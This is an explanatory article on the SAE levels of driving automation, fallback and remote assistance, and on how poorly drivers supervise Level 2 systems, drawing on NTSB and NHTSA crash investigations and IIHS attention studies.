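# Level 4 automated driving and supervised driver assistance: responsibility, remote intervention and disengagement

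## What the SAE levels say about who is driving

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle continuously, not just for a moment in an emergency. In some cars, a driver-assistance system steers and controls the speed while the owner watches the road and corrects the system's mistakes. Other cars, which can look much the same from the pavement, travel with the driver's seat empty. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such car, a Jaguar I-Pace that Waymo was operating in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026 with nobody inside.

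Software steers both cars, but they differ in who must notice hazards and who must act if the equipment fails. The owner of the family car must do both throughout the trip. Nobody in the Jaguar had either responsibility, and a passenger would not have taken them on by getting in.

Engineers and regulators sort such systems into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, maintains the scale in a document known as J3016. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published a set of levels in 2013, and SAE adopted most of it in January 2014, adding a sixth level for full automation, according to the previous edition of J3016 (SAE International, 2018). SAE worked with the International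 Organization for Standardization (ISO) on the 2021 revision, mainly to clarify the line between Levels 3 and 4 and to add terms for people who support a vehicle from a distance, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). ISO and SAE International (2021) also issued the text under an ISO number, and describe the two versions as technically equivalent.

A successor to SAE International's April 2021 edition is in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, lists a committee draft under the same title, from a project that began in August 2023. The 2021 edition still seems to be current. A retail catalogue lists it as the latest, the NTSB cited it in March 2026, and California has based its newest definitions on it.

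### The driving task and the terms around it

Everything in the scale depends on one definition. The dynamic driving task is all the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, in which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles sets out its rules for automated vehicles, takes the wording over from J3016 almost unchanged. It has six subtasks:

1. steering;
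2. accelerating and braking;
3. watching the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
4. carrying out that response;
5. planning manoeuvres, such as a lane change;
6. making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals and gestures.

Engineers usually group items 3 and 4 as "object and event detection and response." The task does not include scheduling the trip or choosing the destination, so someone who orders a robotaxi and enters an address is not doing any of the driving.

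The scale covers only systems that do some of this work on a sustained basis. SAE International leaves out automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and lane keeping assistance (the kind that nudges a drifting car back) because they act only momentarily, which does not change the driver's role. A car whose only automated function is braking for pedestrians is therefore at Level 0. Conventional cruise control is also at Level 0 because it holds a set speed without reacting to the car in front.

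The operational design domain is the set of conditions a system is designed to work in, which can include the area, type of road, weather, time of day and traffic. One example SAE International gave in 2018 is a feature that works only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Another is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in daylight and on a prescribed route. All the conditions have to hold at once, so the freeway feature leaves its domain if heavy rain sets in, even if the road and traffic are still suitable.

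How hard a system is to build depends much more on its operating domain than on its level. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because physical barriers keep everything else out of their way. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

The remaining terms describe what happens when normal driving cannot continue. A performance-relevant system failure is a malfunction, in the automation or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving task. Examples include a faulty radar sensor and a burst tyre. California adds that degraded performance is enough, even without total failure. The definition by ISO and SAE International excludes brief lapses in a Level 1 or Level 2 feature that result from its inherent design limits. For example, a feature that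 loses a faint lane marking on a bend for a second or two has not failed, because it has reached its design limits and the driver is there to compensate.

Fallback is the response to a performance-relevant failure or to leaving the operational design domain. A human who performs the fallback may take over and keep driving, or may stop the vehicle. An automated driving system (ADS), meaning any system at Levels 3 to 5, performs it by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. SAE and ISO treat driving and fallback as separate abilities, and Level 3 exists because a system may be able to drive without reliably being able to perform the fallback.

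A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The 2021 edition added the words "stable, stopped"; the 2018 definition had only "a condition". Under the newer wording, a car with a fault that is creeping towards the hard shoulder is still performing the fallback and has not yet reached a minimal risk condition. To reach this condition, a Level 4 vehicle may pull out of traffic, return to its depot, or stop in the path it was already following, depending on the failure and the surroundings.

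### The six levels

The table below uses these terms to summarize the levels. "System" means the driving automation system, which is an ADS at Level 3 and above.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
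| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who becomes the driver | Limited conditions |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive |

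From Level 1 onwards, each step down the table changes one column, except the step from Level 2 to Level 3, which changes two. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, is a Level 1 feature, and adding sustained steering makes the combination Level 2. At Level 3, the system takes over watching the road, and the person serves only as the fallback. This is the largest change for whoever sits in the driver's seat, because that person stops being the driver while the system is engaged. Because the person is still driving at Levels 1 and 2, SAE International (2021) lists those levels as "driver support features" in its one-page chart for a wider audience.

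The Level 2 entry in the second column is slightly simplified. A Level 2 system can detect enough to follow a lane or slow down behind another car, but its detection and response are limited and tied to steering and speed. The driver has to do the rest, which in practice means watching everything, because the driver cannot tell which events the system will recognise.

Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in the last column. Under the 2018 explanations, a Level 5 vehicle could pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road, because a human driver could not manage those conditions either. It could also stay inside one country for legal or business reasons without losing its level. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a short guide to the SAE classification, that no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026. According to the guide,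 Honda sold the first Level 3 car in 2021, Mercedes-Benz followed in 2023, and Waymo launched the first Level 4 taxi service in 2020. Level 2 systems are the familiar ones, found in cars from BMW, Ford, Tesla and others.

### A lane closed for roadworks

Suppose a road crew has closed the right-hand lane of a freeway with cones and a flashing arrow, and a car is approaching in that lane with its automation engaged. The demand on the person in the driver's seat, if there is one, varies greatly with the automation's SAE level.

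At Level 2, the car may steer straight at the cones, because the driver-assistance system is keeping to its lane and set speed and may not be able to recognise cones. The definition of Level 2 does not require the system to give a warning, so the driver has to notice the arrow unprompted, judge whether the system will react, and brake or steer if it will not. The driver is also responsible for deciding whether to use the feature near a work site at all. If the car hits the cones because the system could never recognise them, SAE does not class this as a performance-relevant system failure, since the feature worked as designed and the driver did not complete the task.

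At Level 3 the ADS monitors the road, and the design lets the person in the driver's seat stop monitoring it. That person becomes the fallback-ready user, someone who is able to drive and receptive to a request to intervene. A request to intervene is a notification from the ADS that the user should promptly perform the fallback. For a feature whose domain excludes construction, the sequence is roughly as follows.

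1. The ADS detects that it is about to leave its operational design domain.
2. It issues the request to intervene.
3. It goes on driving for at least several seconds.
4. The user takes over, becomes the driver, and steers round the cones.

ISO and SAE International describe a closely similar case, in which a car using a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene and the user takes over to drive around it. The car never stops, so a minimal risk condition is unnecessary.

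Being receptive is less demanding than watching. The 2018 edition compares it to noticing a ringing telephone without having monitored the telephone. It is still demanding, though, because "several seconds" is not long. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres in five seconds. The user must also respond, without any request, to obvious mechanical trouble such as a burst tyre, which they can feel whether or not the ADS has detected it.

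If the user does not respond, the vehicle may stop in its lane using what the standard calls a failure mitigation strategy, which is a function of the vehicle and not of the ADS. Some Level 3 features can instead park the vehicle on the hard shoulder when it is clear. They remain at Level 3 because a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever its domain requires one, not only where there is a clear shoulder.

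At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If the manufacturer designed the ADS to handle roadworks, merging into the next lane is ordinary driving. If the closure is outside the domain, the ADS performs the fallback and brings the car to a minimal risk condition. It may first alert someone in the driver's seat, who may choose to take over, but it cannot depend on that person responding. In the empty Jaguar there was nobody to alert. Waymo's cars can also get information or advice from a remote employee (remote assistance), but the ADS still does the driving. An ADS that depended on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, would not be Level 4. SAE gave that case in 2018 as an example of a Level 3 feature.

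A Level 4 car that stops short of traffic cones and waits there may fully meet the definition, even if it annoys the drivers behind it. The level doesn't indicate how smoothly the car handles such situations.

### Features, roles and duties

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021) that statements about the standard are too often misleading or wrong. Some of these mistakes come from treating the level as a property of the car.

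SAE International assigns a level to the feature engaged at a given moment, and one car may have several features at different levels. The same car could offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, and it is at Level 0 when all of them are off. Its owner might be the driver on the way to the motorway, a fallback-ready user in the jam, the driver again after it, and a bystander while the car parks itself. The term "Level 3 car" is therefore imprecise unless it means a car with a Level 3 feature switched on. Giving the whole vehicle a level is less misleading when only a Level 4 or 5 ADS can drive it, because that ADS is engaged whenever the vehicle is driving.

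SAE also lists the popular words "autonomous", "self-driving" and "robotic" among its deprecated terms. People use "self-driving" both for cars with no driver on board and for cars whose driver must watch the road constantly. California's regulations still use "autonomous vehicles" throughout, though they define the term by reference to Levels 3 to 5.

The levels also describe the role the design assigns, not how well anyone performs it. In SAE's example, a driver who turns on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road is still the driver. The same holds at Level 2, where a driver looking at a phone does not make the system Level 3, even if it drives well for the next ten miles. Under the 2018 explanations, a Level 3 user who improperly falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user. An automated system's mistakes do not change its level either. In Austin, the empty Jaguar stopped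 for a school bus, then drove past it while the bus's stop arms were out, acting on a wrong answer from a remote worker. Texas law forbids this and the NTSB is investigating, but the system was still Level 4.

A company developing a Level 4 system may put a safety driver, whom California calls an "autonomous vehicle test driver", behind the wheel. This person has to watch the road, supervise the ADS and be able to take over at any time. To an onlooker, a Level 2 driver does the same job. Yet SAE International called it incorrect to classify such a system as Level 2, because the level depends on the intended product and not the test arrangement. Similarly, under California's definition, a vehicle remains an autonomous test vehicle even if a person monitors it and performs the fallback. A prototype's level therefore indicates who will have to watch the road once the product is finished, while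 who watches during a test depends on whether there is a safety driver.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it knows about its own design. SAE explained in 2018 that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level from outside. An observer can count how often a driver intervenes, but cannot tell from that count whether the design relies on those interventions. A company could therefore describe the same hardware as a driver-assistance system or as an unfinished ADS, and quite different rules would apply. California DMV can look beyond the company's label when determining whether a vehicle's features meet Levels 3 to 5. It may rely on any relevant information, such as demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other regulators and media sources. It counts both vehicles that are capable of those levels and vehicles whose makers are aiming for them. This seems sensible,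 although it leaves room for argument in individual cases because evidence about capability and evidence about intent can conflict.

Finally, J3016 is descriptive. ISO and SAE International reprint SAE's notice that use of the document is entirely voluntary, and the 2018 explanations stated more bluntly that the standard imposes no requirements and implies no judgment of performance. Falling short of Level 4 does not make a feature unsafe or "non-compliant". The numbers name different divisions of labour, so Level 4 does not imply higher quality than Level 2, and there is no Level 2.5.

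The market also uses numbers between the SAE levels. The Hungarian motoring site Vezess, in *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), reported on United Nations rules of January 2026 that let driver-assistance systems begin a lane change or an overtaking manoeuvre without the driver's separate approval. On motorways the driver's hands may be off the wheel while this happens. People in the trade call this "Level 2++", but the pluses have no legal effect, and the driver is responsible for a manoeuvre that the system started. Under SAE's definitions it is still Level 2, because the system takes over some of the planning but the driver still has to watch the road and respond.

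Duties and safety standards come from regulators, while SAE's taxonomy is voluntary. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported in June 2026 the formal approval of the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. Lawmakers also use SAE's definitions in their own rules. California's rules include Levels 3 to 5 of the April 2021 edition of J3016 in their definition of an autonomous vehicle, and nobody may operate a vehicle in autonomous mode on the state's public roads except as those rules permit. J3016 itself creates no duty, but once a state has adopted its definitions, the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 determines which set of rules a company has to follow.

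The scale has a more practical weakness for ordinary drivers. In *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, Koopman (2021) argued that consumers need something they can understand from a single picture, which J3016 will not provide. His alternative classifies vehicles by the user's experience rather than by the design of the underlying technology, according to who is responsible for driving, for driving safety and for other safety matters. His objection seems right for consumers, but it matters less for engineers and regulators, who can be expected to learn what fallback means. J3016 does contain the information a car buyer needs, in its columns on watching the road and on fallback, but a new owner who sees only "Level 2" cannot learn from that label that they must keep watching the road.

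## Supervising a driver-assistance system: what the human must do and how well people do it

Supervising a driver-assistance system is a separate job from driving and has its own difficulties, though it looks easier because the driver's hands and feet may have nothing to do for miles. Both crash investigators and researchers who filmed volunteers in their cars have found people doing it badly.

### The supervisor's task

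On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Its driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford swerved right and narrowly missed the Honda. Neither the Ford's driver nor BlueCruise braked or steered to avoid it, and the crash killed the Honda's driver, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). To prevent the crash, the Ford's driver had to do all of the following.

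1. Watch the road, far enough ahead to see the Chevrolet swerve and look for the reason.
2. Predict what the system will do. The NTSB concluded that a stationary car, at night and at that speed, was probably beyond the Ford's collision-avoidance equipment, but a driver can hardly work that out from the seat.
3. Notice that the system is about to make a mistake. Here the only sign was that the car was not slowing down.
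4. Decide between the brake and the next lane, and check whether the next lane is free.
5. Take over, which means bringing the hands back to the wheel and a foot to the brake.
6. Stabilise the car. In a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, a driver ahead of the Ford swerved round two stopped cars, then lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

Someone driving without automation also has to watch, decide and keep the car stable, but their hands are already on the wheel. Automation adds the work of predicting what the software will do and catching its mistakes.

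Drivers can also take over the steering without realising that the car is still controlling its speed. Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, combines cruise control with a steering function called Autosteer. A firm enough pull on the wheel switches off Autosteer but leaves cruise control running. In one set of cases, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counted 55 crashes that followed such a pull, 43 of them less than five seconds later. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) attributes the crashes mainly to inattentive drivers combined with the design of the system.

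A driver cannot count on a warning either, since a system that has not detected an obstacle cannot warn about it. NHTSA has studied such failures in crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable Level 2 system that also follows a route and changes lanes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect that poor visibility had impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

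### A time budget at 30 mph

At 30 mph a car travels 13.4 metres per second. Crash records contain a few measurements of how long people took to regain control, some from San Antonio and some from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Each measurement comes from one driver on one night, so they are examples rather than averages.

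| Interval | Time | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: eyes back on the road until the driver steered | about 1 s | 13 m |
| Tempe: eyes back on the road until the driver braked | about 1.7 s | 23 m |
| San Antonio: "hands on the wheel" alert until the car sensed the driver's hands | up to 2 s | up to 27 m |
| Tempe, earlier in the trip: alert until the driver took control | 3 s | 40 m |

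Braking firmly, at 7 m/s², takes a further distance of about 13 metres (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 13.4² ÷ 14).

Suppose a stationary van comes into view 60 metres ahead. A driver who is watching and takes 1.7 seconds to start braking travels 23 metres before braking and 13 metres while braking, and stops 24 metres short of the van. If the same driver looks down at a screen for two seconds just as the van appears, the car travels another 27 metres before the driver reacts, and hits the van at about 13 mph. A driver who relies on an alert and needs three seconds after it to take control must hear it at least 53 metres, or four seconds, from the van, whereas in Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

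Even a driver who is watching, and who may want to wait and see whether the system brakes, has to brake while it may still be about to do so. A system that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², would start about 30 metres from the van, but a driver who takes 1.7 seconds to react has to start reacting at 36 metres. By the time the driver can see that the car is not braking, it is too late to stop, and the car hits the van at 20 mph or more. A driver with a foot already over the pedal might react in one second, which would leave about 0.3 seconds to decide.

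Stopping distances grow quickly at motorway speed because braking distance rises with the square of the speed. On the same assumptions, the Ford in San Antonio needed about 136 metres to stop, which is just over four seconds of travel at that speed.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

If drivers step in early, most of their interventions will turn out to be unnecessary. A driver who has braked unnecessarily twenty times will probably wait a little longer the next time. Better software strengthens this tendency to wait, because it gives drivers fewer errors to catch and more reason to trust it.

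The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and handle unusual cases. The operator gets little practice at the work and has to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, which people do poorly.

If every dangerous error that the driver misses ends in a crash, the crash rate is the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share the driver misses.

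- System A makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles. Its driver is alert and misses 1% of them, so there is a crash every 100,000 miles.
- System B makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. Its driver has relaxed and misses 5%, so there is a crash every 200,000 miles.

System B makes one-tenth as many errors as System A, but it only halves the crashes. If its driver missed 10% of its errors, the improvement would vanish, and at 20% System B would crash twice as often as System A. The real percentages are hard to establish because an error that the driver catches usually leaves no record outside the car. Researchers have, however, measured drivers' attention.

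### Attention over weeks of use

Much of this research comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation funded by insurers. Its *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) examined how willing drivers are to step in. Some systems, such as Autopilot, switch off when the driver tries to share the steering. In the study, drivers used to such systems were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in awkward situations than drivers whose systems tolerate some manual steering.

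Two month-long trials, also from 2024, measured distraction itself. IIHS ran them with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and reports both in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. In the first, 29 volunteers, in groups of 10, 10 and 9, drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, for four weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* compared the odds that a driver would be handling something else, or driving with both hands off the wheel, during manual driving, adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist. It also compared the first two weeks with the last two.

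In the later weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two of the groups got worse over the month. Drivers in the third did badly from the start and were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers could not say whether changes in Volvo's software explained the differences between the groups.

In the second trial, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, according to the trade site Electronics360. That is about one warning every three miles. Around half of the warnings came when the driver had one hand on the wheel. Many drivers soon learned the interval between reminders and did just enough to satisfy them. IIHS president David Harkey said that people trained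 to think attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

An earlier IIHS study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, helps separate the effect of automated steering from that of automated speed control. As drivers of a Range Rover Evoque got used to adaptive cruise control, they became more likely to look at or pick up a phone, but they were no more likely than manual drivers to take both hands off the wheel. Drivers using Pilot Assist, which also automates steering, were more likely to do so.

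These samples are small, and the cars are not the latest models. Drivers also choose when to switch the automation on, and they may well choose quiet stretches of motorway where a glance at a phone seems less risky, which could explain some of the gap between automated and manual driving. None of these trials was large enough to measure crashes. But the NTSB cites other on-road studies, across several makers, that found similar results. Drivers in Level 2 mode did more unrelated tasks than in manual driving, and both their average and their longest glances away from the road lasted longer.

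### What NHTSA found in Autopilot crashes

In some crashes, a driver's lapse in attention coincided with an error by the system. NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes that police or firefighters had marked with lights, flares or cones. In 2022 it widened the investigation to examine whether Autopilot undermined drivers' supervision. Fortune (2022) reported from the agency's documents that, in the crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the crash. Many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla asks, but took no evasive action.

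NHTSA's final analysis, from April 2024, covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, a person or an object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

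For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 70 mph, a hazard five seconds ahead is 156 metres away. A driver who took 1.7 seconds to react and then braked firmly would stop in about 123 metres. In most of these crashes the driver had time to act, but few did. In the 135 incidents where investigators could trace the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78% did not steer or steered less than a second before it.

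All of these drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention, which is the most damaging finding for the car's design. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined weak driver checks with a system that would operate in many situations. Other systems the agency tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed lane centring by themselves.

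NHTSA looked only at crashes, so its figures don't measure how often Autopilot drivers caught an error in time, or how attentive the same people would have been without Autopilot. The crashes show that a driver could satisfy the car's attention checks and still fail to notice a fire engine.

### The recall and the FSD investigations

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States. Tesla acknowledged in its filing that Autopilot's controls might in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision, although Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The recall's software update made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, added checks, and allowed the car to suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay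 attention.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. The same month, it opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because cars with the update had also crashed and the agency's own tests had raised doubts. Even a high completion rate can't show that the remedy worked, because it measures only how many cars received the software.

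NHTSA has since turned to FSD. In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it examines a suspected defect in depth. The analysis covers 3,203,754 cars (NHTSA, 2026) and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla started work on a better way to detect poor visibility the day after it reported the fatal crash to the government. It estimates that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

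A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic offences such as running red lights and turning into the wrong lane. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Chinese news-agency report on its opening, lists 2.88 million cars, 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with another vehicle. The supervisor's task is a little different in these cases, since a driver who waits to see whether the car will stop for a red light may already be in the junction. A further inquiry concerns how Tesla reports its crashes, according to the news site Electrek.

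*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed a man in New Jersey, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three others from federal filings that November. The filings record that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but much of the detail is redacted. The fact that a system was engaged is also weak evidence about the cause of a crash. When a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (*Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, Law360).

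### A trained supervisor in Tempe

Private owners get little or no training for supervision, but trained professionals can also supervise poorly. The best-documented case is the Tempe crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing an ADS in a Volvo XC90 on a fixed route, with one safety driver at the wheel. She had completed a three-week training course and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake.

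At 9.58 pm a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

- 6 seconds before impact, the safety driver looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.
- At 5.6 seconds, the radar detected the pedestrian, with the car at 44 mph. The software took her for a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. At each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was walking into the car's path.
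- At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold back from braking for one second, in case the alarm was false, and to give the safety driver no alert during that second.
- At about 1 second, the safety driver looked up.
- At 0.2 seconds, an alert sounded and the system planned a gentle slowdown.
- At 0.02 seconds, she began to steer. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her, and the safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

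A driver travelling at 44 mph who reacts in 1.7 seconds and brakes firmly needs about 62 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in just over three seconds at that speed. The safety driver was looking down when the car was that far from the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least to hit her more slowly.

While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, including one unbroken stretch of 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video.

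About 19 minutes before the crash, however, the system had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and she had taken control within three seconds. But Uber's design depended on her intervening even without an alert.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its safety drivers contributed. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize between two sets of commands. This left a distracted driver as the only protection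 against an error that the developers expected their unfinished system to make occasionally.

### How cars check on their drivers

The older method of checking a driver's attention uses a sensor that measures torque, the slight twisting force of hands on the steering wheel. The sensor is cheap, but it can't detect where the driver is looking, and a driver can satisfy it by tugging at the wheel or hanging a weight on it. The newer method uses a camera that faces the driver, with software that estimates where the eyes are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, the instrument panel or the central screen.

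If the system classifies the driver as inattentive, it starts a series of alerts. In the Ford Mach-E, the first comes after the driver has looked away for five continuous seconds. A driver looking at the instrument panel first gets only a visual message, then three seconds later a stronger alert that uses two senses at once. A driver looking elsewhere gets the stronger alert immediately. Many systems end the series by slowing the car. Some also use a lockout, which withdraws the feature from a driver who keeps ignoring the alerts. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, Tesla adopted an early version of the lockout after a fatal Autopilot crash, and a driver who "strikes out" loses Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

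The NTSB's work on the two Ford crashes shows how a gaze camera can measure correctly and still fail to prompt an alert when a driver is distracted. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen for four seconds in total and at the road for one, in three glances of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Each glance at the road restarted Ford's five-second countdown, so the system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, and did not alert him. It had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

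In the Philadelphia crash, where the Ford killed two people, the camera system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for the final five seconds. An image from the car showed a rectangular object in her hand at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had a volunteer sit in the same posture in another Mach-E and look at a phone held in that position, first upright and then sideways. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the windscreen, because the camera is on the steering column and cannot see objects between the wheel and the windscreen. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so better monitoring alone might not have prevented either death.

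Euro NCAP, the European body that gives new cars safety ratings, has stricter criteria. It requires an alert when the driver looks away for more than three seconds at a time, and also when glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds. The driver in San Antonio would probably have exceeded the 10-second limit, depending on whether he looked ahead for long enough between the two alerts. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard, though NHTSA is doing research towards one.

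Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera since 2024. Its owner's manual says that this monitoring will not activate if the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Digital Trends reports that a driver in British Columbia was filmed in July 2026, apparently asleep behind large sunglasses at about 100 km/h with two children in the car. That October, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. Its driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this.

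Hands-free driving makes the car rely more on the camera to check the driver's attention, since it can no longer use steering torque as a second check. It also makes takeover slower. The San Antonio driver had answered each of two earlier requests to hold the wheel within two seconds, which is quick, but at 75 mph the car travels about 67 metres in that time. When a system can start lane changes itself, as the UN rules of January 2026 permit, the supervisor must also predict those.

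Some makers have gone further and relaxed the requirement that drivers pay attention. When someone asked Elon Musk in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Nearly every US state forbids texting at the wheel, and FSD is still a Level 2 system. A driver who reads a message for five seconds at 30 mph travels 67 metres, more than the distance to the van in the earlier example.

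### Whether the pair does better than a person alone

People who drive without automation also look at their phones, drink and fall asleep, so a supervised system could make the roads safer even if supervision is poor. The argument is that humans and software make different mistakes. Software doesn't get bored, and a person can understand a police officer's gesture or guess why the car ahead has swerved. If each catches most of the other's errors, the two together should crash less often than either would alone.

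There is good evidence that automatic emergency braking can prevent crashes or make them less severe. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with the emergency braking that Uber had switched off, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk. Without any help from a driver, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Fortune reported that automatic braking at least slowed the car in about half of the early Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes. Emergency braking backs up the driver, who can have it without giving up the steering and does not have to monitor it for hours in case it fails.

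The case is weaker when the person supervises the machine, because their mistakes can cancel out only if they are independent, and they are not. The trials with Volvos and Teslas suggest that drivers are less attentive because the system is doing well. The driver and the system may also fail in the same conditions. Darkness and glare make it harder for both cameras and people to see, and the San Antonio driver remembered seeing only "a black thing" in front of him.

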